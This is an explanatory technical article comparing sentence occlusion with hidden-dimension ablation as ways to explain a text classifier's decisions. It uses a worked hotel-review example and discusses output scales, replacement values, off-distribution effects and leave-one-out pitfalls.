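# Occluding sentences and occluding hidden dimensions: what each shows about a text classifier

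## What a text classifier computes and what occlusion measures

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose output doesn't include a reason for the answer. Occlusion is one of the oldest and simplest ways to look for that reason. An analyst removes either a piece of the text, such as a sentence, or one of the many numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, then runs the network again and records how much the output changes.

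### From a review to a probability

Take a short hotel review: "The room was clean. The staff were friendly and quick. The rate was far too high." The classifier has to decide whether the guest would recommend the hotel. (All scores for this example are illustrative.)

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If no word is split, the review has 19 tokens. Many classifiers put a special marker in front, which makes 20 positions. The network then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for the token at each position. In a modest-sized classifier, the list has 768 entries.

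A transformer, the usual architecture, updates these vectors layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these updates as a running sum. The paper is about language models that predict the next token, but a transformer classifier has the same kind of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) or feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

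After the last layer the classifier needs a single vector for the whole review. Depending on the design, it takes the vector at the front marker, takes the one at the last token, or averages over all positions. This is the pooled vector $p$. The last part of the classifier, the head, is usually linear: it multiplies each coordinate of $p$ by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant,

$$z = w \cdot p + b.$$

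The result $z$ is the logit, a class score that can be any number. For a yes-or-no decision, the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability. If the hotel review gets a logit of 2.1 for "would recommend", the probability is 0.89, and the decision flips when the logit drops below zero. With more than two classes, the head computes one logit per class, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one. All of this also applies to networks other than transformers. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) uses the same linear head on top of an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word.

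### Stream coordinates and MLP neurons

A hidden vector is the list of numbers the network computes at a given layer and position, and a hidden dimension is one coordinate of that vector. In a transformer, "hidden dimension" can mean two different things.

A hidden dimension can be either a coordinate of the residual stream or an MLP neuron. The example network has 768 stream coordinates at each position. The MLP block projects the stream vector onto a larger set of units, called neurons (typically four times as many, so 3,072 here), applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and projects the result back down. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. A neuron therefore generally changes all 768 stream coordinates at once, and each coordinate receives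 contributions from the embedding, the attention blocks and thousands of neurons.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture doesn't favor any particular set of directions for writing the stream's vectors as coordinates. Every block takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back through another. Rotating the stream and adjusting all those maps to match would therefore produce a network that gives the same output for every text but has different numbers in its coordinates. The score of "coordinate 212" would change, although the classifier's decisions would not. MLP neurons lack this symmetry because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so a rotation would change what it does.

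In practice, the coordinates of a trained network look different from arbitrary directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer. The pattern vanished when they randomly rotated the stream. They tentatively attribute it to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights during training, because Adam treats each stored weight separately. They also trained models in which every block worked in its own randomly rotated basis, and these performed essentially as well as the ordinary model. A few stream coordinates may well stand out in an occlusion analysis, but that alone is poor evidence that each holds a concept.

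### The occlusion score

The general formula is short. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, writes the relevance of a part $x_i$ of the input $x$ as

$$r(x_i) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $f$ is the output for the class of interest and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without that part. The part can be a word or a sentence. For sentence $j$ of the review this gives the sentence score,

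$$S_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without sentence } j).$$

For a hidden dimension, let $h$ be the hidden vector at the chosen layer and position and let $g$ stand for the rest of the computation, so that $g(h) = f(x)$. The dimension score is

$$D_i = g(h) - g(h \text{ with } h_i \text{ replaced by } v),$$

where $v$ is the replacement value, often zero. The subtraction is the same in both formulas, but the interventions are not. Removing a sentence makes the whole network run afresh on a shorter text. Replacing a coordinate leaves everything below the chosen layer as it was for the full review, and only the later steps change. There is a practical difference too: sentence scores require nothing more than the ability to run the classifier, once on the full text and once per sentence, whereas dimension scores require access to its insides.

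With the logit as output, the review might give these sentence scores:

| Sentence removed | Logit without it | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|
| The room was clean. | 1.2 | +0.9 |
| The staff were friendly and quick. | 0.7 | +1.4 |
| The rate was far too high. | 3.6 | −1.5 |

Suppose that coordinate 212 of the pooled vector has the value 0.8 and that its weight in the head is 0.5. Setting the coordinate to zero lowers the logit by $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, from 2.1 to 1.7, so the dimension score is +0.4.

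A positive score means that occluding the part lowered the output, so the part supported the class in this text. A negative score means that occluding the part raised the output. For example, the complaint about the rate has a negative score because the output for "would recommend" is higher without it. The sign depends on the class. If the analyst had recorded a logit for "would not recommend", the complaint would presumably have had a positive score.

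A score of zero is harder to interpret. The network may not have used the part, the part may have had two effects that cancelled out, or another part may carry the same information. For example, if the guest had praised the staff twice in nearly the same words, removing either sentence might barely move the logit. A hidden dimension that already equals its replacement value also scores exactly zero, whatever its role in other texts.

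### Where the method comes from

The method of scoring a unit by removing it predates its use on text. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky used it to find which input and hidden units a small network could do without. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, over the whole training set. They chose this over the size of a unit's outgoing weights because large weights can cancel one another, the units they feed may already be saturated, and a constant could replace a unit whose activity hardly varies. In one toy problem with four inputs, A predicted the answer perfectly and B only correlated with it, at 0.6. Training still put a sizeable weight on B (1.23, against 3.15 for A), but the removal score was 5.36 for A and close to zero for the other three inputs.

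Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko applied the with-and-without comparison to single predictions in 2008, and Harbecke credits them with introducing it as a way to explain a classifier's output for one particular input. The best-known early example comes from images. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and tracked the probability of the correct class. The probability dropped sharply when the square covered the object, which suggested that the network was locating the object and not merely using the background. They also used the square to check their visualizations, by recording the activity of one hidden feature map as the square moved. Harbecke describes the 2014 version as a check on other explanation methods, which leaves out its use in finding what the classifier relied on.

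Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied one formula to words, to the dimensions of word embeddings and to hidden units. Their paper is the closest precedent for a side-by-side analysis of words and dimensions, but it does not contain one. The dimension scores came mostly from networks that tagged or classified single words, and the word scores came from separate sentiment models, so the two sets of scores never applied to the same decision.

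### One text or a whole dataset

Li and colleagues computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label for each example, then averaged these changes over examples. Both steps make their scores differ in meaning from a plain difference for a single text.

Dividing by the original value gives extra weight to examples on which the model was already confident. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, the negative log-likelihood grows from about 0.01 to 0.105, a relative increase of roughly 9.5. A fall from 0.50 to 0.25, which is a much larger loss of probability, gives a relative increase of 1. The use of the correct label changes the reading of the sign as well: a negative score there marks a word that misled the model, such as "revelatory" in a negative review that called a film flat but praised one performance. (Anyone implementing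 the formula should also know that its printed sign runs opposite to the text. As printed, it gives important parts negative scores.)

Averaging turns local explanations, each about one input, into a global one about the model's general behaviour, but it can hide parts that matter for only a few inputs. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network on a rule that covered fifteen of sixteen input patterns, plus one exception. One hidden unit came to handle the rule and another the exception. The average relevance, which they estimated with a derivative, was 1.49 for the rule unit and only 0.17 for the exception unit, although the exception unit is the one that matters on the pattern it handles. Averaging signed scores can also hide a part that has large effects in both directions, since scores of +1 on half the texts and −1 on the other half average to zero.

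A hidden dimension such as coordinate 212 exists for every review, so its average over ten thousand reviews is well defined, but a sentence such as "The rate was far too high" may occur in only one of them. Li and colleagues could average a word's score over all the test examples containing that word. Whole sentences seldom repeat, so a sentence score nearly always describes only one text.

### Necessary and sufficient parts

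A part is necessary if removing it changes the decision, and sufficient if it alone preserves the decision. Occlusion tests for necessity, but a large score does not mean that a part is necessary. In the example, the staff sentence has a score of +1.4, but the logit without it is still 0.7 and the classifier still predicts "would recommend". Neither sentence of praise is necessary. If removing both lowers the logit to −0.6, the pair is necessary even though neither sentence is, and removing one sentence at a time would not show this. If the staff sentence alone gets a logit of 2.4, it is sufficient.

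Li and colleagues studied necessity by searching for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible as the text grows, so they trained a second model to choose the words. They rewarded it only when the label changed, and the reward was smaller the more words it removed. They tested this on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which have separate ratings for aspects such as rooms and service. For sufficiency, they cite work from the same year by Lei and colleagues, who used a separate generator to extract a subset of the text that leads to a similar decision.

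Both definitions also apply to hidden dimensions. A set of coordinates is necessary if replacing all of them flips the decision, and sufficient if replacing every other coordinate in the vector leaves the decision unchanged.

### Why the two lists do not line up

Sentence scores and dimension scores can be in the same unit. The +1.4 for the staff sentence and the +0.4 for coordinate 212 are both changes in the same logit. But a rank correlation between the two rankings can't be computed because they have no items in common. The first ranks three sentences, while the second ranks the 768 coordinates of the pooled vector, or 184,320 coordinates if the analyst takes the stream at all 20 positions after each of 12 layers.

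Any coordinate of the pooled vector may depend on all three sentences, because attention moves information between positions from the first layer onward. The praise may raise coordinate 212 while the complaint lowers it. The dimension score reflects only the net value.

Recent papers suggest that some hidden dimensions, at least MLP neurons, can be described in words. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained tools for splitting a network's activity into simpler pieces. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that concise descriptions fit neurons. An old objection is that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,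 Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These results concern language models and may not hold for a classifier trained to sort hotel reviews.

Even a good description, though, generalizes over many texts. One neuron that Shone and Dunlap looked at adds the name "John" both when the topic is the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An analyst who knows this knows what the neuron contributes, but not which sentence of a given text activated it. If a neuron were labeled "complaints about price", the third sentence of the review would be a likely cause of its activation, but the analyst would still have to remove that sentence and see whether the activation changed. Stream coordinates usually have no label, so the analyst has to rely on the measurement alone. For this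 review and its pooled vector, that means measuring 3 × 768 = 2,304 separate changes, one for each pairing of a sentence with a coordinate.

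## Choosing the output to measure and the replacement value

The formulas for the sentence score and the dimension score don't specify which number counts as the output or what replaces the occluded part. Either choice can reorder a ranking, and the choice of replacement can also turn a positive score into a negative one.

### Logit, probability or loss

For a two-class model, the usual candidates are the correct class's logit $z$, its probability $p$, and the loss $-\log p$, which training minimizes. Each can be computed from the others, but equal changes in one do not produce equal changes in another. If the logit falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls by about 0.016, from 0.998 to 0.982. If the logit falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls by about 0.46, from 0.73 to 0.27. The probability saturates, or barely changes, when the classifier is nearly certain of either class. The loss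 saturates only when the classifier is nearly certain of the correct class. The two falls in the logit above raise the loss by 0.016 and 1.0, but a fall from −4 to −6 raises it by almost 2.

Here are the hotel review's sentence scores on two of the scales:

| Sentence removed | Logit score | Probability score |
|---|---|---|
| The room was clean. | +0.9 | +0.12 |
| The staff were friendly and quick. | +1.4 | +0.22 |
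| The rate was far too high. | −1.5 | −0.08 |

The complaint has the largest score by absolute size on the logit scale and the smallest on the probability scale. The full review already has a probability of 0.89, so removing the complaint can add at most 0.11. The signed order, from most supportive to most opposed, is the same in both columns. This is always true for a single text and a single logit, because the probability rises whenever the logit does. The choice of scale matters when an analyst ranks by absolute size, compares or averages scores across texts, or has more than two classes.

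With more than two classes the plain logit has a flaw of its own. Adding 1 to every logit changes no probability, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out. Suppose that removing one sentence lowers all the class logits by 2, and removing another lowers only the predicted class's logit by 1. The first sentence gets the larger score, although removing it leaves every probability where it was. Subtracting the logit of a rival class, usually the runner-up, fixes this. (The single logit of a two-class model is already such a difference.)

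Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the output scale matters in GPT-2 XL. Activation patching can run occlusion in reverse. They altered the subject of a factual prompt, for example by replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, then restored one part of the network to its original activity and recorded how much of the original answer returned. The effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when they measured probability, and 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the choice of scale changed which position looked more important.

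Measuring probability also missed a part of the network that works against the right answer. In a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name, one attention head is known to make that name less likely. The altered prompt had already cut the name's probability to 0.03, so the head could barely lower it further, and its measured effect fell below the detection threshold. Occluding the complaint in the hotel review has a similar problem, because the probability is already close to 1 and can barely rise.

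Logits are also better for dimension scores because the effect of zeroing one coordinate doesn't depend on the others. Setting coordinate 212 of the pooled vector to zero lowers the logit by 0.4. The same 0.4 drop lowers the probability by 0.045 in this review, 0.001 in a review with a logit of 6, and 0.10 in one with a logit of 0.2. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several outputs, since each takes little extra compute once the network has run, and trusting the logit difference where they give different results. They also warn that a logit difference can change because an intervention has damaged the network and brought all its answers closer together. In an occlusion analysis, such damage would produce a positive score on any confident prediction.

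Probability is still useful when a decision depends on it. If a hotel site hides every review with a probability below 0.8, its staff will want to know which sentence took a review below that threshold. Software differs in which output it measures, so the settings are worth checking. Interpreto's *Occlusion*, a ready-made implementation that can occlude sentences, uses logits by default, but the example in its documentation uses probabilities.

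The analyst also has to choose which class to score, because the sign of every score depends on it. Scores for the predicted class explain the classifier's decision, while scores for the correct class explain why that decision was right or wrong. The analyst has to keep the class chosen for the full text in every occluded run, even when occlusion changes the decision.

### What to put in place of text

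Deleting text shortens the classifier's input. Replacing it with mask tokens, the special symbols that models such as BERT learn to fill in during pretraining, keeps the length unchanged and marks where text was removed. Replacing its embeddings with vectors of zeros also preserves the positions. The analyst can also substitute other text, usually drawn from a language model.

The main objection to the first three is that they can produce an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The output may then change because the input is strange, not because information is missing. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that treats all ungrammatical text as negative. The occlusion scores would then reflect grammar, whatever the words meant. Cutting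 almost any word from a positive review would produce a large drop, while no cut to a negative review would change the output.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five replacements by how much each reduced accuracy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds on each of two datasets, SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews) and SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), and removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens. The mask token did well, and so did attention masking, which leaves the tokens in place but stops the network from attending to them. A zero embedding was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa on the same data. Sampled substitutes, which are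 supposed to look the most natural, were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar the altered input is to the classifier, though. Mask tokens mark how many words are missing and where, which deletion doesn't do. Sampled words add new content, so a changed prediction may be correct when 80% of a text is resampled. The result for zero embeddings is harder to explain in these ways, since they keep the same positions as mask tokens and add no words.

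A second experiment by Hase and colleagues tests the objection more directly. They trained additional models on both ordinary texts and texts with most tokens removed, so that gaps were no longer unfamiliar. These models lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy on ordinary texts, became up to 22.9 points more robust to removal, and reacted almost identically to the different replacements. Their explanation scores also changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the most damaging removals found by random search lowered confidence by 55.8 points in the standard models and 31.6 in those trained on both kinds of text. This suggests that unfamiliar inputs can account for a good part of a score, although the gap doesn't isolate their effect because the models themselves differ.

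Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, treat the problem as a tilt towards one class. They compare how often a classifier predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with random parts removed. In one of their examples, a scan classifier shifts towards "healthy" as irrelevant regions are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. They found that a linear correction of the logits, fitted so that incomplete inputs get the same class as the complete ones, removes much of this tilt in medical image, text and tabular tasks. The hotel classifier has only one logit, so a correction like this would only rescale and shift its occluded outputs. This could change the size or sign of the sentence scores but would normally preserve their order. The comparison is useful even without the correction. If deleting random sentences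 from a thousand reviews changes far more predictions to negative than to positive, the classifier probably defaults to negative when text is missing.

### Averaging over plausible substitutes

Two methods from 2020 try to keep the input natural. Instead of leaving a gap, they ask what the classifier would output on average if some other likely word stood there. For a word $x_i$ in a text $x$, Harbecke and Alt replace the output without the word by

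$$f(x_{\setminus i}) \approx \sum_{\hat{x}_i} p_{LM}(\hat{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, \hat{x}_i),$$

where $p_{LM}$ is the probability that a language model gives to the substitute $\hat{x}_i$ in this context. In practice they hide the word, let BERT draw 100 substitutes, run the classifier on each completed text, average the probabilities, and subtract that average from the original probability.

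Their worked example is a film review, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending," which the classifier labels negative with a probability near 1. Deleting "forced" barely changes this because the rest of the review is negative enough without it. Replacing "forced" with "familiar" or "cold" leaves the probability of "negative" at 1, but replacing it with "warm", "beautiful" or "wonderful" lowers the probability to below 0.001. The sixteen most frequent substitutes make up 43 of the 100 draws, and their weighted average probability is about 0.55, so "forced" would score about 0.45 on those draws alone.

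Both results are right, and they answer different questions. Deletion tests whether the classifier still reaches its decision when the word is gone. The average measures how much the output depends on knowing which word stood there, compared with knowing only the context. If the language model gives the original word a probability $q$, and $m$ is the average output over all the other candidates, the score works out as

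$$f(x) - \big[q f(x) + (1-q)m\big] = (1-q)\,(f(x) - m).$$

If the context makes a word 90% certain, the word's score is therefore only a tenth of the difference, however heavily the classifier relies on it. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how much information the word adds to its context, but it will mislead anyone who takes the score as a measure of how much the classifier uses the word.

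Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, compute the same kind of average without random draws. They run the classifier on every word in BERT's vocabulary with a likelihood above 0.00001 and weight the outputs by likelihood, rescaling the weights to sum to one. They then compare log-odds, which for a two-class model are the logits up to a constant factor. Because they average probabilities before converting to log-odds, the result differs from an average of logits. For example, if two equally likely substitutes give logits of 6 and 0, the average logit is 3, but the mean probability of 0.75 corresponds to a logit of 1.1.

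Kim and colleagues argue that fixed replacements can give too much importance to tokens that carry little sentiment. For example, the classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive, and replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers this to 0.890. Over 500 explanations, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.175 with zero replacement and 0.053 with sampling from BERT. To test faithfulness, Kim and colleagues also replaced the top-scoring words one by one and tracked how fast the probability fell. Sampling did best, at 0.497 against 0.517 for an unknown-word token and 0.528 for zero replacement (lower is better). But the replacement words in this test also came from BERT, which may favour sampling because it had used BERT to score the words.

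The choice of replacement clearly affects explanations. Harbecke and Alt correlated their word scores, which use sampled replacements, with deletion scores inside each sentence. The average correlations were 0.60 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on judging grammaticality. A low correlation is expected on the last task, because deleting a word from a grammatical sentence often makes it ungrammatical. It is less clear whether sampling gives better explanations than deletion. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, had a large language model write fluent fillings for masked words and fitted a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. On film reviews, the resulting scores matched the words that human annotators had marked as important better than scores from random deletion did (0.681 against about 0.51, where 0.5 is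 chance). Free paraphrasing, which is also fluent, scored only 0.439. The comparison covers 150 texts and measures agreement with human annotators, who may have marked words that the classifier did not use. The language model was also instructed to keep the label in half of its fillings and to push towards another label in the rest, so the fillings are not a neutral sample of the words that might have appeared there.

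### Why deletion suits whole sentences

The evidence against deletion comes from removing words and tokens. Removing "were" from "The staff were friendly and quick" leaves broken English, but removing the whole sentence leaves a two-sentence hotel review, and the classifier's training data very likely included reviews like that. Deleting a sentence is also easy to interpret, because the shortened review is a text the guest could have submitted, and the sentence score is the exact difference that leaving the sentence out would have made.

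Hase and colleagues supply part of the defence themselves. They argue that, for one trained model, the cause of a drop is clear even on off-distribution inputs, because the analyst replaced the features and the output changed. This answers an earlier argument that nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strange input caused the drop. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs that training never covered, the output depends partly on accidents such as the random seed. This objection is weaker when the input is a short, grammatical review. It is stronger if the sentence after the occluded one begins with "But they", if all the training texts had a fixed format, or if the classifier uses length as a cue.

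Sampling gets harder as the gap grows. Kim and colleagues stopped their replacement test at 20% of a text's tokens because BERT's guesses get worse as more of the context is missing. In the hotel review, the complaint alone is 7 of 19 tokens, or 37%. A language model filling that gap might write about the pool, the breakfast or the price again, and each would bring in an opinion. Averaging over many such sentences compares this complaint with whatever else a guest might have written there. That comparison is reasonable, but deletion is probably the better place to start for someone who wants to know how the complaint affected the decision.

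### What to put in place of a coordinate

A hidden vector has no equivalent of deletion, since the next layer needs a number in every slot. For a coordinate of the pooled vector under a linear head, the effect of that number is easy to write down:

$$D_i = w_i\,(h_i - v).$$

The replacement value $v$ is the reference point from which the analyst measures the coordinate. Here are three coordinates of the review's pooled vector, with made-up values:

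| Coordinate | Value | Weight | Dataset mean | Score with zero | Score with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| 305 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | +0.90 | +0.03 |
| 77 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

Coordinate 305 looks the most important when the replacement value is zero. Its importance nearly disappears when the replacement is the mean, because the coordinate is large in every review and so provides little information about this one. Coordinate 77 is usually active but is inactive in this review, so its effect can be detected by replacing it with the mean but not with zero.

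Zero is easy to use, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for the network. Zero is easier to justify for an MLP neuron, because a neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the stream. Using the mean removes what varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant, which *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) cites as an advantage. But the mean can also be an unnatural value. If a coordinate is near −1 in half the reviews and near +1 in the other half, its mean is near zero, a value that may not occur in any review.

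Taking the replacement value from another text avoids that problem. The analyst can draw many texts at random and average the resulting scores. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that this differs from inserting the average value. The two methods give the same logit score under a linear head, but generally not deeper in the network. The analyst can also choose a specific text, such as the same review with "The rate was very fair" as its last sentence. The score then shows how that difference affects the output through the coordinate, and controls for everything the two reviews share.

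The network's output for an empty text need not be neutral, even though it seems a natural zero point. The network has probably never seen an empty text in training. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) reports that a transformer classifier that averaged over positions did not give all classes equal probability on an empty or fully masked input. An analyst who uses the empty text as the reference should report its logit along with the scores.

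### How much of a dimension score comes from the replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, found a way to quantify the off-distribution objection inside a network. Replacing a component's activity can do damage by deleting information about the text or by "spoofing", their term for giving later layers false or contradictory information. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the text deletes everything the component held about it, so if one such replacement does less damage than another, the difference must be spoofing. They searched for the constant that does the least damage on average. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, replacing the activity with this constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as using values drawn from other texts.

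On those figures, nearly nine tenths of a typical zero-replacement effect came from using zero as the replacement rather than from the loss of information. However, the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and setting one coordinate out of 768 to zero is a much smaller change. The best constant is also only the best on average over a dataset, so it may be a poor reference for one particular review.

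Conclusions from such effects can also depend on the replacement value. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), sub-networks seemed to work slightly better on the band of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the replacement values came from other inputs, but in none when they were means. When they were zero, the advantage vanished, and in two models it reversed.

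Replacement values taken from real texts can also produce unnatural hidden states, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the natural values of two coordinates fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, with one text at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of the first text with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin and therefore outside the disc, even though each value comes from a real text. They prove that enough such swaps will leave the natural range for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. The departure is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but they call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that no real text uses.

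An intervention can change a model's output through a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. To test ways of detecting this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, silent on all the test prompts, so that they knew which interventions depended on them. On a pronoun task, two common measures of how close the modified vector lay to natural ones did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had worked through a planted pathway. Holding later neurons within their natural ranges and measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked better, but this became unreliable when every planted neuron stayed within its own range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on unnatural activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of intervention,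 a search deliberately restricted to directions that avoid the genuine signal.

This is mildly reassuring for an ordinary occlusion analysis, because the analyst is not searching for an intervention that works. But Liu and Chen tested swaps and shifts between natural states. They did not test replacement by zero, which Li and Janson give more reason to distrust.

### A procedure for both sets of scores

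No replacement is neutral for every classifier, so the practical answer is to use two and see what survives.

1. Fix the output before looking at any scores. The logit of the class predicted for the full text is a good default, or its difference from the runner-up's logit if there are more than two classes. Keep the probabilities in a second column.
2. Compute every score under two replacements that are likely to go wrong in different ways. For sentences, use deletion and a run of mask tokens of the same length. For hidden dimensions, use the dataset mean and values drawn from other texts or, if the layer feeds straight into a linear head, where those two agree on average, the mean and zero. Any comparison between texts or models has to use the same replacement throughout, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises for deletion tests.
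3. Report both sets of scores and say which parts change sign or move by several ranks. Don't average the two sets, since they have different reference points. In the table above, coordinate 212 keeps its sign and most of its size under both replacements. The entry for coordinate 305 should read "+0.90 against zero, +0.03 against the average review".

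## Occluding sentences

The usual name for scoring sentences by deleting them one at a time is leave-one-out. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Run the classifier on the full text and note the predicted class and its logit.
3. Delete one sentence, run the classifier on the rest, and note the logit of the same class. Repeat for every sentence, starting from the full text each time.
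4. Subtract each of these logits from the logit for the full text.
5. Sort the sentences by score.

A text with $n$ sentences takes $n + 1$ runs, which is 4 for the hotel review and 37 for a document of 36 sentences. The runs are independent, so a computer can process many at once, but long documents still take a lot of computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes faster but less accurate approximations, such as ranking the sentences with a smaller model and running the large one only on the most promising.

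### Splitting the text

The scores depend on where the software splits the text. If it missed the full stop between the hotel review's two sentences of praise, it would treat them as one unit. Separately, the two sentences score +0.9 and +1.4, but the logit without both is −0.6, so the combined unit would score +2.7, much larger in magnitude than the complaint's score. Similarly, a long sentence can outrank a short one simply because it contains more.

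Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, split contracts, financial reports, government web pages and ordinary prose into sentences, table rows and headings. A new unit starts after a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space and a capital letter or digit. It also starts at a line break, unless the next line seems to continue a sentence. They added exceptions for cases such as initials, but the rules still made the clause number "2.2." in one contract a separate unit. To limit the computation needed for leave-one-out, they capped each document at 64 units by repeatedly merging the two adjacent units with the shortest combined length, which affected 21% of their questions. They fixed the rules before running any model, which is good practice because an analyst who has seen the scores can change the splits to move almost anything up the ranking.

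Headings need separate treatment. Deleting the heading "Problems we had" from a review changes how the classifier processes every line under it, so the heading's score includes some of the effect of those lines. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme version of this problem. Removing the question from a prompt disrupts a language model's output regardless of the evidence, so the question can receive nearly all the credit. Cheng and colleagues therefore delete only parts of the document, never the question or the answer options. An analyst can likewise leave headings in place, or score each heading together with the text below it.

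Pronouns and other backward references cause a similar problem. A medical abstract in Cheng and colleagues' data reports that a walk in Hyde Park improved lung function, and the next sentence adds that walking on Oxford Street weakened "these beneficial responses". Without the Hyde Park sentence, a reader can't tell which responses those were. Its score therefore reflects both its own content and its role in making the next sentence intelligible. One remedy is to replace the reference with the noun it stands for, check that this barely changes the output for the full text, and then compute the scores. Another is to measure the effect of deleting both sentences together, as well as each one alone.

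### Why word scores don't add up to a sentence score

It may seem possible to score the words and add up the scores in each sentence. Jin, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, show what goes wrong, using the phrase "not interesting". Occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score, because the text becomes less negative without it. Here are some made-up logits for "positive":

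| Text | Logit |
|---|---|
| The film is not interesting | −2.0 |
| The film is not | −0.5 |
| The film is interesting | +2.0 |
| The film is | 0.0 |

The score for "interesting" is −2.0 − (−0.5) = −1.5, and the score for "not" is −2.0 − 2.0 = −4.0. They add up to −5.5, but deleting the whole phrase changes the logit from −2.0 to 0.0, so the phrase scores only −2.0.

This is because the two words interact. Let $a$ be the effect of adding "not" on its own, $b$ the effect of adding "interesting" on its own, and $c$ the extra effect of having both. In this example $a = -0.5$, $b = 2.0$ and $c = -3.5$. Deleting one word from the full sentence removes that word's own effect and the interaction, so the word scores are $a + c$ and $b + c$. Their sum counts $c$ twice, while the score for deleting the whole phrase, $a + b + c$, counts it once.

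Jin and colleagues measure an interaction by subtracting the scores of the parts from the score of the whole, and they note that this requires scoring each part independently of the other. With leave-one-out scores, the subtraction gives $-2.0 - (-5.5) = +3.5$, which has the right size but the wrong sign.

Deleting a sentence whole avoids the double counting inside that sentence. Interactions between sentences remain.

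### Repeated evidence and joint effects

If a decision needs two sentences, such as one giving a price and another giving the guest's budget, deleting either removes the whole effect, so each gets full credit for it. If two sentences carry the same information, deleting one changes little, so both get too little credit. This happens mildly in the hotel review, where deleting the two sentences of praise separately lowers the logit by 0.9 and 1.4, a total of 2.3, but deleting both together lowers it by 2.7.

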